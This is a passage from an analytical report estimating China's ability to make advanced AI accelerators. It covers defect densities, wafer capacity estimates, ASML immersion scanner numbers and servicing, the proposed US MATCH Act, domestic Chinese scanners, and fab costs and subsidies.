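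A small rise in defects would cancel this gain. At 0.19 defects per cm², an N+4 wafer would give no more computing power than an N+3 wafer at 0.14, and at 0.25 it would give about a fifth less. Huawei could also keep the same number of transistors and shrink each die to about 330 mm². A wafer would then hold 178 dies, and the process could have up to 0.24 defects per cm² before the advantage disappeared. In practice the dies would shrink less, because memory cells and edge circuits do not shrink as much as logic.

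The extra exposures are a bigger drawback. A 5 nm-class wafer needs about twice as many exposures as a 7 nm-class one, so the same scanners produce about half as many wafers. Even if the defect rate were the same, the smaller dies would raise each wafer's computing power by less than 40%. A state short of scanners would therefore get more computing power by staying with a 7 nm-class process. A denser process makes more sense if packages, memory or electricity run out first, since it gets more work out of each accelerator.

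### What leading developers use

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, and extending the seven-month trend gives about the same number for the end of that year.

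That number is approximate. Epoch AI has put the power draw of Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, but Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) gives 946 MW and ranks New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW. A site's computing capacity depends on how many chips are running, so its H100-equivalent figure is uncertain too.

A developer can have more compute than its biggest site holds. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as a user of both Colossus 1 and New Carlisle. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. A developer with a tenth to a fifth of that stock would have had 1.5 to 3 million.

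The table shows how many wafers China would have to start each month to make enough Ascend 950s in one year for various amounts of computing power. The wafer counts account for the 20% packaging loss.

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | D = 0.14 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,100 | 7,900 | 21,500 |
| 1.4 million (Colossus 2, projection for 2026) | 7,100 | 11,100 | 30,100 |
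| 2.5 million (largest training run, two-year projection) | 12,800 | 19,800 | 53,800 |
| 5 million (Meta's Hyperion site when complete) | 25,500 | 39,600 | 107,700 |
| 23 million (Nvidia's output in 2026) | 117,000 | 182,000 | 495,000 |

A developer could collect chips over two years, which would halve the monthly requirement. But if the size of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 11 times as big by the end of those two years. The 2.5 million figure comes from Epoch AI's projection for a single training run, which grows more slowly than the largest data centre would at that rate.

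China's largest sites need far fewer wafers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 has reached 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would take about 4,900 wafers at 0.14 defects per cm², or 21,000 on a poor process with 0.5 defects per cm². Even 21,000 wafers is about one month of China's advanced production by the lowest estimate.

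### Conflicting estimates of capacity

SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month, or about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). Most of these wafers are used for older kinds of chip. Analysts' estimates of how many SMIC can process at 7 nm differ by more than a factor of two.

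Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC had the capacity to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that SMIC's production would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to China Daily (2025). This is only a tenth of SMIC's total, so Jefferies presumably meant advanced wafers. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* also gives 50,000, but as SMIC's target for the end of 2025.

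The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure in February 2026. Its sources put China's output of 7 nm- and 5 nm-class chips at the time at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

Part of the difference may be between capacity and output. An analyst who counts scanners and clean rooms would include an unfinished production line, while a source who counts finished wafers would not. Unfinished lines are a more plausible explanation than idle ones, because SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines before it could get the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form working production lines that year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge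 chip output by 5x in two years* interprets this as a remark about advanced tools, though Zhao did not say so.

The bank UBS's estimate seems to fall in between, at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. But it covers several "advanced" fabs, which Tom's Hardware takes to include 28 nm and 22 nm processes that can't make competitive AI processors. Tom's Hardware also treats the figures as existing capacity, though the UBS sentence it quotes is about "capacity expansion". Yearly additions seem more likely, because UBS reports a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Additions would total 80,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026, so one more year of similar growth would reach the target. If the figures were total capacity, it would have to nearly triple in 2027. Either way, the UBS figures can't be used to settle the disagreement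 over 7 nm.

Morgan Stanley's much lower figure of 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, which Wccftech reports, covers mainly Huawei's AI chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. At 32 working dies per wafer, those roughly 2.5 million dies would take about 6,500 wafers a month. The two estimates of wafers used for AI chips are therefore close, even though analysts disagree about the total.

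Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which must be a mistake. A wafer holds only about 80 of the 910-series dies, so 20,000 wafers could produce at most 1.6 million a month, even with no defects. At 32 working dies per wafer, they would produce about 640,000 a month, or nearly 8 million a year.

### Phones, rival designers and the same wafers

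The wafers needed for Huawei's known products provide a check on the estimates. Ahmad and Wagner measured the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². At 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 370 working phone chips of that size, so McGuire's figure of 50 million a year would take 11,300 wafer starts a month. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take another 2,700, and 430,000 910Cs, which would take 2,800 if SMIC made all their dies. The total is about 17,000, which just fits within Nikkei's figure of 20,000.

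On a process with 0.5 defects per cm², the phone chips would take 18,700 wafer starts a month and the 950s 11,500, for a total of about 30,000. Allowing for clustered defects lowers the total to about 23,000. With a process this poor, Nikkei's figure of 20,000 can be right only if Huawei makes fewer phone chips than McGuire thinks, or smaller ones. Some of its cheaper phones may well use smaller dies, but the calculation also leaves out other companies' chips, which would raise the total. Output somewhat above 20,000 wafers a month, from a process with fairly few defects, seems to fit the evidence best.

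The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a year China could make from a given number of wafer starts a month, if every other input were plentiful. The last two columns exclude the wafers needed to make 50 million phone chips.

| Wafer starts per month | All to AI, D = 0.14 | All to AI, D = 0.5 | Phones first, D = 0.14 | Phones first, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei's upper limit) | 3.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.7 million | 0.06 million |
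| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis, end of 2025) | 8.8 million | 2.1 million | 6.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 100,000 (target for 2027 or 2028) | 19.6 million | 4.6 million | 17.4 million | 3.8 million |

With 20,000 wafers and few defects, China could make phone chips and still have enough logic dies for a Colossus 2-sized cluster each year. With many defects, phone chips would take nearly all the wafers. In that case, Beijing could get almost 1 million H100-equivalents a year by giving up Huawei's phones, which a state could impose even though a commercial company would resist it.

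By July 2026, 15 rival AI chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). One of them is Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A wafer that goes to Cambricon still adds to the national supply of computing power. But dividing wafers this way makes it harder to equip a single frontier developer, because chips from different designers need different software and are difficult to combine in one training run.

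Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data-centre processors. If the United States and Taiwan stopped this, SMIC would have to make these chips too. SMIC also plans to reserve about 5% of its capacity for research and development, according to TrendForce.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company does not have enough capacity to meet even Chinese demand. He did not say what kind of capacity he meant. Tom's Hardware blames SMIC's slow expansion at 7 nm and 6 nm, and Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Epoch AI thinks memory is the tighter limit. The 1.5 million Ascends it forecasts for 2026 would need only about 5,600 wafer starts a month at 0.14 defects per cm², which supports that view. If the defect density were much higher, logic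 dies could be scarce too.

### The targets for 2028 and 2030

Unnamed sources told Nikkei that China wants to raise its advanced output to 100,000 wafers within one to two years, or by early 2028 at the latest. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) adds a goal of another 500,000 by 2030, also attributed to unnamed sources. Neither goal is an official plan.

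China would have to add 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year to go from 20,000 to 100,000 in two years. Zhao expected SMIC to add about that many in 2026, but his figure covers all its processes, and Tom's Hardware thinks much of the growth will be in older ones. SMIC would have to devote its entire expansion to advanced chips, or other companies would have to supply the rest. If capacity had already reached 45,000, as Patel and colleagues estimate, China would need to add only 27,500 a year.

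Other Chinese companies have very little capacity so far. Hua Hong expected to make several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the chip designer Biren intends to use the production line, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that fabs linked to Huawei could together overtake SMIC within a year. But in February 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips, while firms linked to Huawei were building pilot lines.

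If China reached 100,000 wafers with few defects and used all of them for AI, it could make about 20 million H100-equivalents a year. That would approach Nvidia's output for 2026, though Nvidia will have increased production by the time China gets there. With 0.5 defects per cm², the same wafers would yield fewer than 5 million. That increase could still be enough to equip one leading developer, depending on how quickly the largest clusters grow.

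The goal for 2030 is much less credible. Another 500,000 wafers a month would slightly exceed SMIC's current capacity at all nodes. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC added only enough 300 mm capacity for 8,000 more wafers a month, a rate that would add 32,000 over a year. China would have to expand several times faster, on processes that need far more machines per wafer. Zhao expects chip capacity to be very tight throughout 2027 and until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He thinks memory for AI may be roughly in balance after that, while processors could remain scarce.

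## The immersion scanner fleet: numbers, servicing and domestic replacements

China reportedly aims to produce 100,000 advanced wafers a month. On a 7 nm-class process, where each immersion scanner supports 1,750 to 5,300 wafers a month, that would take 19 to 57 scanners. On a 5 nm-class process, it would take 44 to 95. Chinese fabs already have several times that many, but it is less certain that they could keep them accurate, because ASML still maintains the machines and the US Congress may soon try to stop it from doing so.

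### Counting the machines

Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* puts the number imported from ASML by early 2026 at 343, which is probably the same estimate. DUV machines include "dry" scanners, which don't use a film of water and print coarser patterns, so the immersion fleet could be smaller.

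Most of the machines appear to be immersion scanners, judging by their price. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If they added about 170 machines in that time, they paid an average of about $76 million each, which is roughly what an immersion scanner costs and far more than a dry one.

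ASML's production figures suggest a slightly lower total. The company typically installs about 130 immersion scanners a year, and China took most of them in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. If China took a third in 2025, in line with its share of all ASML tools, it received about 43 that year. To add 170 over the two years, it would have needed nearly all of ASML's immersion output in 2024. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion scanners, but Tom's Hardware reports that it sold only 11 worldwide in its 2024 financial year. China's fleet seems most likely to number 280 to 340 immersion scanners.

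Chinese buyers began stockpiling ASML machines before the Dutch controls of September 2023. Shen's *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* reports that they had imported $2.58 billion worth by July of that year, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected. The economist Sander Tordoir described this as a spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025 and, according to TrendForce, to 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

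China's falling share of ASML's sales overstates the slowdown in its spending, because ASML's sales to other countries are growing. China provided 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, including servicing, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML's revenue was €32.7 billion in 2025, and it forecasts €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026. China would therefore spend about €8.8 billion in 2026, down less than a tenth from €9.5 billion in 2025.

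### Who has the scanners

Perhaps half of the fleet is accurate enough for the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip. Models newer than the NXT:1970i and 1980i have needed a Dutch licence since September 2023, so most of the machines that arrived later are probably those two models. Patel and colleagues judge the 1980 series fully capable of 7 nm-class work. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that export rules keep these machines from particular Chinese companies but let others buy them. China also has some newer scanners that it imported before the controls. SemiWiki's analyst counts nine or more of them at SMIC.

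The table multiplies several possible fleets by the output per scanner derived earlier. It assumes that every other machine and material is plentiful.

| Scanners making advanced logic | 7 nm-class wafers a month | 5 nm-class wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (SMIC's newest, at minimum) | 16,000 to 48,000 | 9,500 to 20,000 |
| 50 | 88,000 to 265,000 | 53,000 to 113,000 |
| 170 (about half the fleet) | 298,000 to 901,000 | 179,000 to 383,000 |
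| 340 (the whole fleet) | 595,000 to 1.8 million | 357,000 to 765,000 |

The number of scanners in the country therefore does not limit advanced output today. Even if SMIC makes 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, it needs at most 29 scanners for them, less than a tenth of the fleet. The number would start to matter only at the reported goal for 2030, which adds 500,000 wafers a month to the earlier target of 100,000. Making all 600,000 would take between 113 and 343 scanners, and the entire fleet is 343.

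Most of the immersion scanners are in fabs that make other products. The memory maker CXMT, which also has no EUV scanners, expects to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, which is a rough assumption, CXMT needs between 39 and 67 scanners at that rate. Its needs are probably rising, since VietTimes reports that it began mass-producing a denser generation of memory by multipatterning in September 2026.

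Subtracting CXMT's machines and those for advanced logic leaves around 200 or more for storage memory and older logic chips. At ten immersion exposures per wafer, 200 scanners could process at least 2.1 million wafers a month, more than four times SMIC's total capacity at all nodes. Many scanners are therefore probably underused or not yet installed in a production line. This fits a report in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that CXMT and the storage-memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

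The state has considerable power to reassign these machines. Most of the money that foreign toolmakers earned in China in 2024 came from state-owned companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. But moving a scanner means taking it apart, installing it in another clean room and recalibrating it, work that ASML's engineers normally do. Taking one from CXMT would also reduce memory production by 5,000 to 9,000 wafers a month, if each wafer needs 20 exposures. Since AI chips need memory too, the state would do better to take idle scanners first and then those that make 28 nm chips.

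### What servicing supplies

A scanner loses accuracy as it runs. Its excimer laser produces light by sending electrical discharges through a gas, and these gradually erode the electrodes. Lenses age under the ultraviolet light, and the parts that hold the water in place wear out. ASML's engineers replace these components and recalibrate the lens and the moving stage. They also match the machines so that a layer from one scanner lines up with a layer from another. Software updates correct further errors.

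Chinese fabs already run their scanners without full service from ASML. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can maintain most of its machines in China, but not with export-controlled American spare parts, according to Tom's Hardware. The fabs use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older scanners running, and they have upgraded others through unofficial channels.

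A state trying to replace ASML's service would lack a legal source of the company's specialised parts, and the software and calibration data that engineers use to diagnose faults. It would have enough money. IO+ gives the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Divided among 340 machines, that is $3 million to $4.4 million each, and the true figure is lower because ASML also services dry scanners. A state could pay several times as much.

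### How quickly the fleet would decay

IO+ states that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The article names no engineer, company or study as the basis for this figure. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a servicing ban, claims only that a ban could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". The group has an incentive to predict a fast decline, so its vaguer and probably longer estimate gives reason to doubt that the fleet would stop working after 18 months.

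Yield could still fall that early, because the extra exposures of multipatterning wear machines out faster. If poor alignment raised the defect density from 0.14 to 0.25 per cm², each wafer of Ascend 950s would provide 10.5 H100-equivalents instead of 16.3, even with every scanner still running. Yields of large AI dies would fall long before those of chips with coarser patterns.

The size of the fleet gives China some protection against outright breakdowns. If 30% of its scanners failed each year and nobody could repair them, a fleet of 340 would shrink to 167 after two years and 57 after five. Those 57 would still be enough for 100,000 7 nm-class wafers a month on the least favourable assumptions, if the state gave advanced logic priority for the remaining scanners. At a loss of 50% a year, fewer than 57 would remain after three years. In both cases, makers of memory and older chips would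 bear most of the shortage. Technicians could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, though parts that wear out, such as laser electrodes, fail at similar rates on every scanner.

A ban might also give Chinese engineers access to machines that ASML now services. The pseudonymous lithography veteran Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that builds lithography machines. Aishengna could then dismantle scanners, extract their data and hire ASML's local staff, who would be especially valuable because they know how to keep the machines aligned. How much of the lost service these staff could replace without new parts is unclear, so any date for the fleet's decline is a guess.

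### What the MATCH Act would prohibit

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to close the gap between the controls on EUV and those on immersion scanners. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) is about this gap. According to TrendForce (2025), the Center for a New American Security considers continued access to older immersion machines a greater risk than China's EUV prototype.

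Press accounts disagree about whether the bill would ban servicing throughout China or only at certain companies. The version introduced in the U.S. House in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (H.R. 8170), would do both. It defines "countrywide controls" as licence requirements, with a policy of denial, for exporting, transferring or servicing specified equipment anywhere in China. The equipment includes every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so older models that fall outside today's strictest controls would lose servicing too. The bill exempts exports to existing fabs that foreign companies own and run, but the exemption does not mention servicing.

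A second set of restrictions applies to "covered facilities", which include the fabs of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. These fabs would lose servicing for almost any tool with American technology, including etching and deposition machines. Servicing covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. The confusion in the press may come partly from the sponsor's summary. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, describes a country-wide ban on sales but mentions servicing only in connection with the five companies.

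The Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (S. 4281, 2026) uses nearly the same definition of country-wide controls, including servicing. Both bills first require American officials to ask the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt matching rules. If an ally has not done so after 150 days, a deadline that can be extended once by up to 90 days, the United States would extend its own controls to that country's machines. In the Senate version, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security.

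The House committee softened the bill's rules on servicing before approving it. The vote on 22 April was 36 to 8, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), government agencies would list the critical tools and fabs, and allies would have 240 days to respond. All servicing at the listed fabs would need a licence, but the clause requiring it no longer directs officials to refuse. A later clause on reporting refers to "the same standard" for servicing licences, which might bring back a presumption of denial. Under this version, ASML could perhaps continue some maintenance if the administration in office allowed it.

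### The bill in December 2026

Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the measure had changed little, but they did not say whether negotiators had chosen the House or the Senate wording on servicing. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

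Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply. That could be either the House committee's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension, so it does not show which version survived. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a post in the newsletter Amuse on X that opposes the measure, reports that the Senate's amendment to the defence bill kept the shorter deadline. If the president signed the law in late December, American controls could begin to apply to ASML between May and August 2027. Chinese fabs would have until then to buy more scanners and spare parts, a risk mentioned in the bill.

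The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said so openly during a visit to Beijing on 25 November, according to Zhang, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The European Union also objects. The Dutch argue that export licensing is a national decision and that a ban would push China to develop its own machines faster. They also have a large commercial interest. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. This is several times ASML's usual service revenue from China, so his figure presumably includes lost machine sales.

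The United States could apply its laws to ASML without Dutch consent, because ASML's scanners contain American components. But obeying those laws could expose the company to penalties in China. IO+ reports that Beijing adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML would have to choose which government to defy, and its engineers in China might leave for Chinese employers either way.

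### China's own immersion scanners

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a 2015 industrial roadmap in which China planned to have domestic immersion scanners before 2025. China appears to be a year or two late. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* relays a report by The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai will build about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which the state founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It took in engineers from two earlier lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines and will use them for testing before any volume production.

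ASML also wants to increase its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027. Aishengna's twenty machines would then equal about 12% of ASML's output by number, and much less by the work they could do. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC has been testing since September 2025 to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model. Aishengna has not published the speed or overlay error of its scanners.

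Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, argues that the first five machines are most likely prototypes. When research institutes exposed the first wafers on ASML's immersion prototypes, each wafer had more than 30,000 defects, and ASML spent years eliminating them. Moving the wafer quickly creates bubbles in the water and leaves droplets behind, so a machine that prints well at low speed may fail at high speed. He suspects that a Chinese scanner would process only a handful of wafers an hour, while a commercially viable one needs to process about 100. Raaijmakers founded a Dutch trade magazine close to ASML's industry, but he also credits SMEE with making reliable simpler machines. SMEE's spin-off claims to have installed 500 of these.

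Slow scanners are less of a problem for a producer that ignores cost. If a Chinese machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and lost the same share of its time as ASML's scanners, it could process 600 to 1,800 wafers a month at the 7 nm class. The 25 machines planned by the end of 2027 would add 15,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, roughly SMIC's present capacity. At ten wafers an hour, they would add a tenth of that. Producing 100,000 wafers a month requires 19 to 57 ASML scanners. To replace them, China would need 56 to 168 machines running at 100 wafers an hour, or three to eight years of production at 20 machines a year.

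This calculation assumes that the domestic machines match the overlay of ASML's. A wafer passes through many scanners, so a new machine must also be matched to the rest of the fleet. Raaijmakers thinks this takes years of calibration and software work, and that it helps explain why Nikon has taken so little of ASML's market. The state could use Chinese scanners sooner for coarser layers and for 28 nm chips, which would free ASML's machines for the finest layers. New Chinese fabs must already buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna will have customers to learn from.

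### Lasers, lenses and resist from abroad

Even an excellent Chinese scanner would depend on foreign suppliers for now. Most of Aishengna's components are domestic, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have limited production in 2026. The table lists what an immersion scanner needs to print a wafer and Chinese suppliers' progress on each item, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

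| Input | Leading suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Excimer laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% of the market | RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm-class tools |
| Projection lens | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | No proven equivalent |
| Coating and developing track | Tokyo Electron, with about 90% | Kingsemi has reached 28 nm-class work |
| Immersion resist | Four Japanese companies lead the wider market for 193 nm resist | Under 1% of supply |

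Resist may be the most exposed of these inputs, because fabs use it up every day and it spoils in storage, while a laser or a track can serve for years after delivery. The chairman of the resist maker Xuzhou B&C expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take another five years. A Japanese embargo on resist would also stop the scanners that China bought from ASML, so domestic scanners alone would not make the fabs independent.

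The MATCH Act could also slow the domestic programme. Chinese chip-equipment makers are covered facilities in both bills as introduced, so the ban on exporting American technology to them could extend to Japanese parts. This is one reason to doubt that Aishengna will build twenty machines in 2027.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China would have its own commercially viable immersion scanner for 7 nm-class chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035, according to Tom's Hardware. News of Aishengna's first machines came a month later and might justify a somewhat earlier date. A subsidised fab could also start earlier, with a scanner that aligns patterns correctly but is not commercially viable.

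A usable machine around 2030 is therefore plausible, but building enough of them to replace ASML's machines would take several more years. If Congress passed the House version in December 2026, the law would expire at the end of 2031, before the earliest year in the AI Futures Project's range.

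## Fabs, subsidies and electricity

Export controls limit which scanners China can buy, but the state can still pay for buildings, wages, power stations and most other machines. These costs are small compared with the price of an AI chip. At $20,000 per wafer, the logic dies in one Ascend 950 cost about $500 if the process has few defects. The chips cost more to run than Nvidia's because they need several times as much electricity for the same work. China's grid is growing fast enough to supply that electricity for one frontier developer. Extra spending does less to shorten the time it takes to train engineers and get a new production line working.

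### What 10,000 wafers a month cost

SMIC's spending gives a rough lower limit for the cost of a fab. *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* (Pan and Goh) reports that the company invested $1.88 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $2.4 billion in the third, an annual rate of about $8.6 billion. Reuters reported that SMIC added capacity for 50,000 wafers (300 mm) a month that year, so each 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity cost about $1.7 billion. This is a lower limit because much of the capacity was for older processes, which have fewer steps and need less precise machines.

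Fabs for finer chips cost more to build. SMIC's joint venture with state funds in Shanghai, set up to make chips at 14 nm and below, had a budget of about $10 billion for 35,000 wafers a month, or $2.9 billion per 10,000 wafers a month. In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on a 5 nm fab in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month, or $6 billion per 10,000, but that includes EUV scanners and American construction costs. A Chinese fab for 7 nm-class chips without EUV probably costs something in between, $3 billion to $6 billion per 10,000.

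Immersion scanners account for little of this budget. A fab of that size needs two to six of them, which would cost $150 million to $460 million at the average price Chinese buyers seem to have paid. Most of the money goes on the building and the hundreds of machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement.

Multipatterning requires more of those machines. Suppose a wafer needs 20 more exposures than it would with EUV, roughly the number for the lowest metal layers and vias of SMIC's N+3, and each is followed by five steps on other machines. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month must then carry out a million more steps a month. A machine that processes 30 wafers an hour for 504 hours a month can do about 15,000, so the fab needs 66 more machines. At an assumed $5 million each, they would cost $330 million. Even if spacers and tighter inspection doubled the number of extra steps,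 the cost would stay below $700 million.

The extra machines would also need about 2,400 m² of clean room, at 36 m² each including access. TSMC planned 160,000 m² of clean room for its first three 5 nm buildings in Tainan, which together make just over a million wafers a year. That is about 19,000 m² for 10,000 wafers a month, so multipatterning would enlarge the clean room by roughly an eighth.

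China can make some of the additional machines itself. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* rates Chinese suppliers as strong in etching, deposition, cleaning and resist coating, especially for 28 nm and older processes. One of them, AMEC, says its tools can also make 5 nm-class chips. But AMEC estimates that domestic machines make up only 15% to 30% of the equipment in Chinese fabs, and many of these machines contain Western parts. A fab with the money for 66 more machines could therefore still have to wait for a few of them, most likely the inspection and measurement tools.

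### Where the money comes from

China reportedly wants to add capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month by early 2028, which would cost $24 billion to $48 billion. Spread over two years, that is roughly 0.1% of China's economic output each year.

The central government funds chip companies mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in them. Its third round is worth about $50 billion, which would cover the whole expansion, but Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing intends this round for makers of chemicals, silicon wafers and chipmaking tools, and later added design software to the list. Fabs must therefore raise much of their capital from banks, local governments and their own sales.

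SMIC raises money from all of these. Its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports $3.2 billion in cash from operations in the first half of the year and $14 billion of debt at the end of June. Financing rose sharply, mainly because of capital from minority shareholders in its subsidiaries. In June 2026 the company issued 547 million new shares in exchange for assets. The Big Fund received the most shares, and the other recipients included development companies owned by local authorities in Beijing.

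Direct grants look small by comparison. SMIC lists only $20 million of government funding among its one-off gains for the half-year, although its other operating income of $171 million may include more. The larger subsidy is probably cheap capital, because state shareholders can accept a lower return than private investors. SMIC and its subsidiaries had $37.9 billion of equity and made a profit of $964 million in six months, an annual return of about 5%. Private investors who wanted 10% would have required about $1.9 billion more profit each year. SMIC also paid no interim dividend.

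SMIC as a whole is profitable, so the state does not have to rescue it each year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Revenue from older chips may be helping to pay for the advanced ones, but the accounts do not separate the two. All the research projects SMIC describes are at 28 nm or older nodes.

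Some of the expansion may also not appear in SMIC's own accounts. In the third quarter the company put $1.31 billion into associates, firms in which it holds a minority stake, and $1.09 billion into its own plant and equipment. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) notes that SMIC did not name the recipients. At least some of its associates are investment funds, so the whole $1.31 billion should not be counted as spending on fabs.

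### Wafer prices

Industry estimates put TSMC's price for a 7 nm wafer at around $10,000. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes, which would mean about $14,000 to $15,000 per wafer.

SMIC's published average is much lower because most of its wafers carry older chips. In the first half of 2026, it was $966 per 200 mm wafer, or about $2,200 per 300 mm wafer, which SMIC counts as 2.25 of the smaller ones.

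These averages also limit how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC can be selling at full price. In the third quarter it sold the equivalent of 1.35 million 300 mm wafers for $3.06 billion. If 50,000 a month were 7 nm-class wafers at $15,000 each, they would have brought in $2.25 billion. The other 1.2 million would have sold for less than $700 each, an implausibly low price. With 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the rest would have averaged about $1,700, a believable price for older processes.

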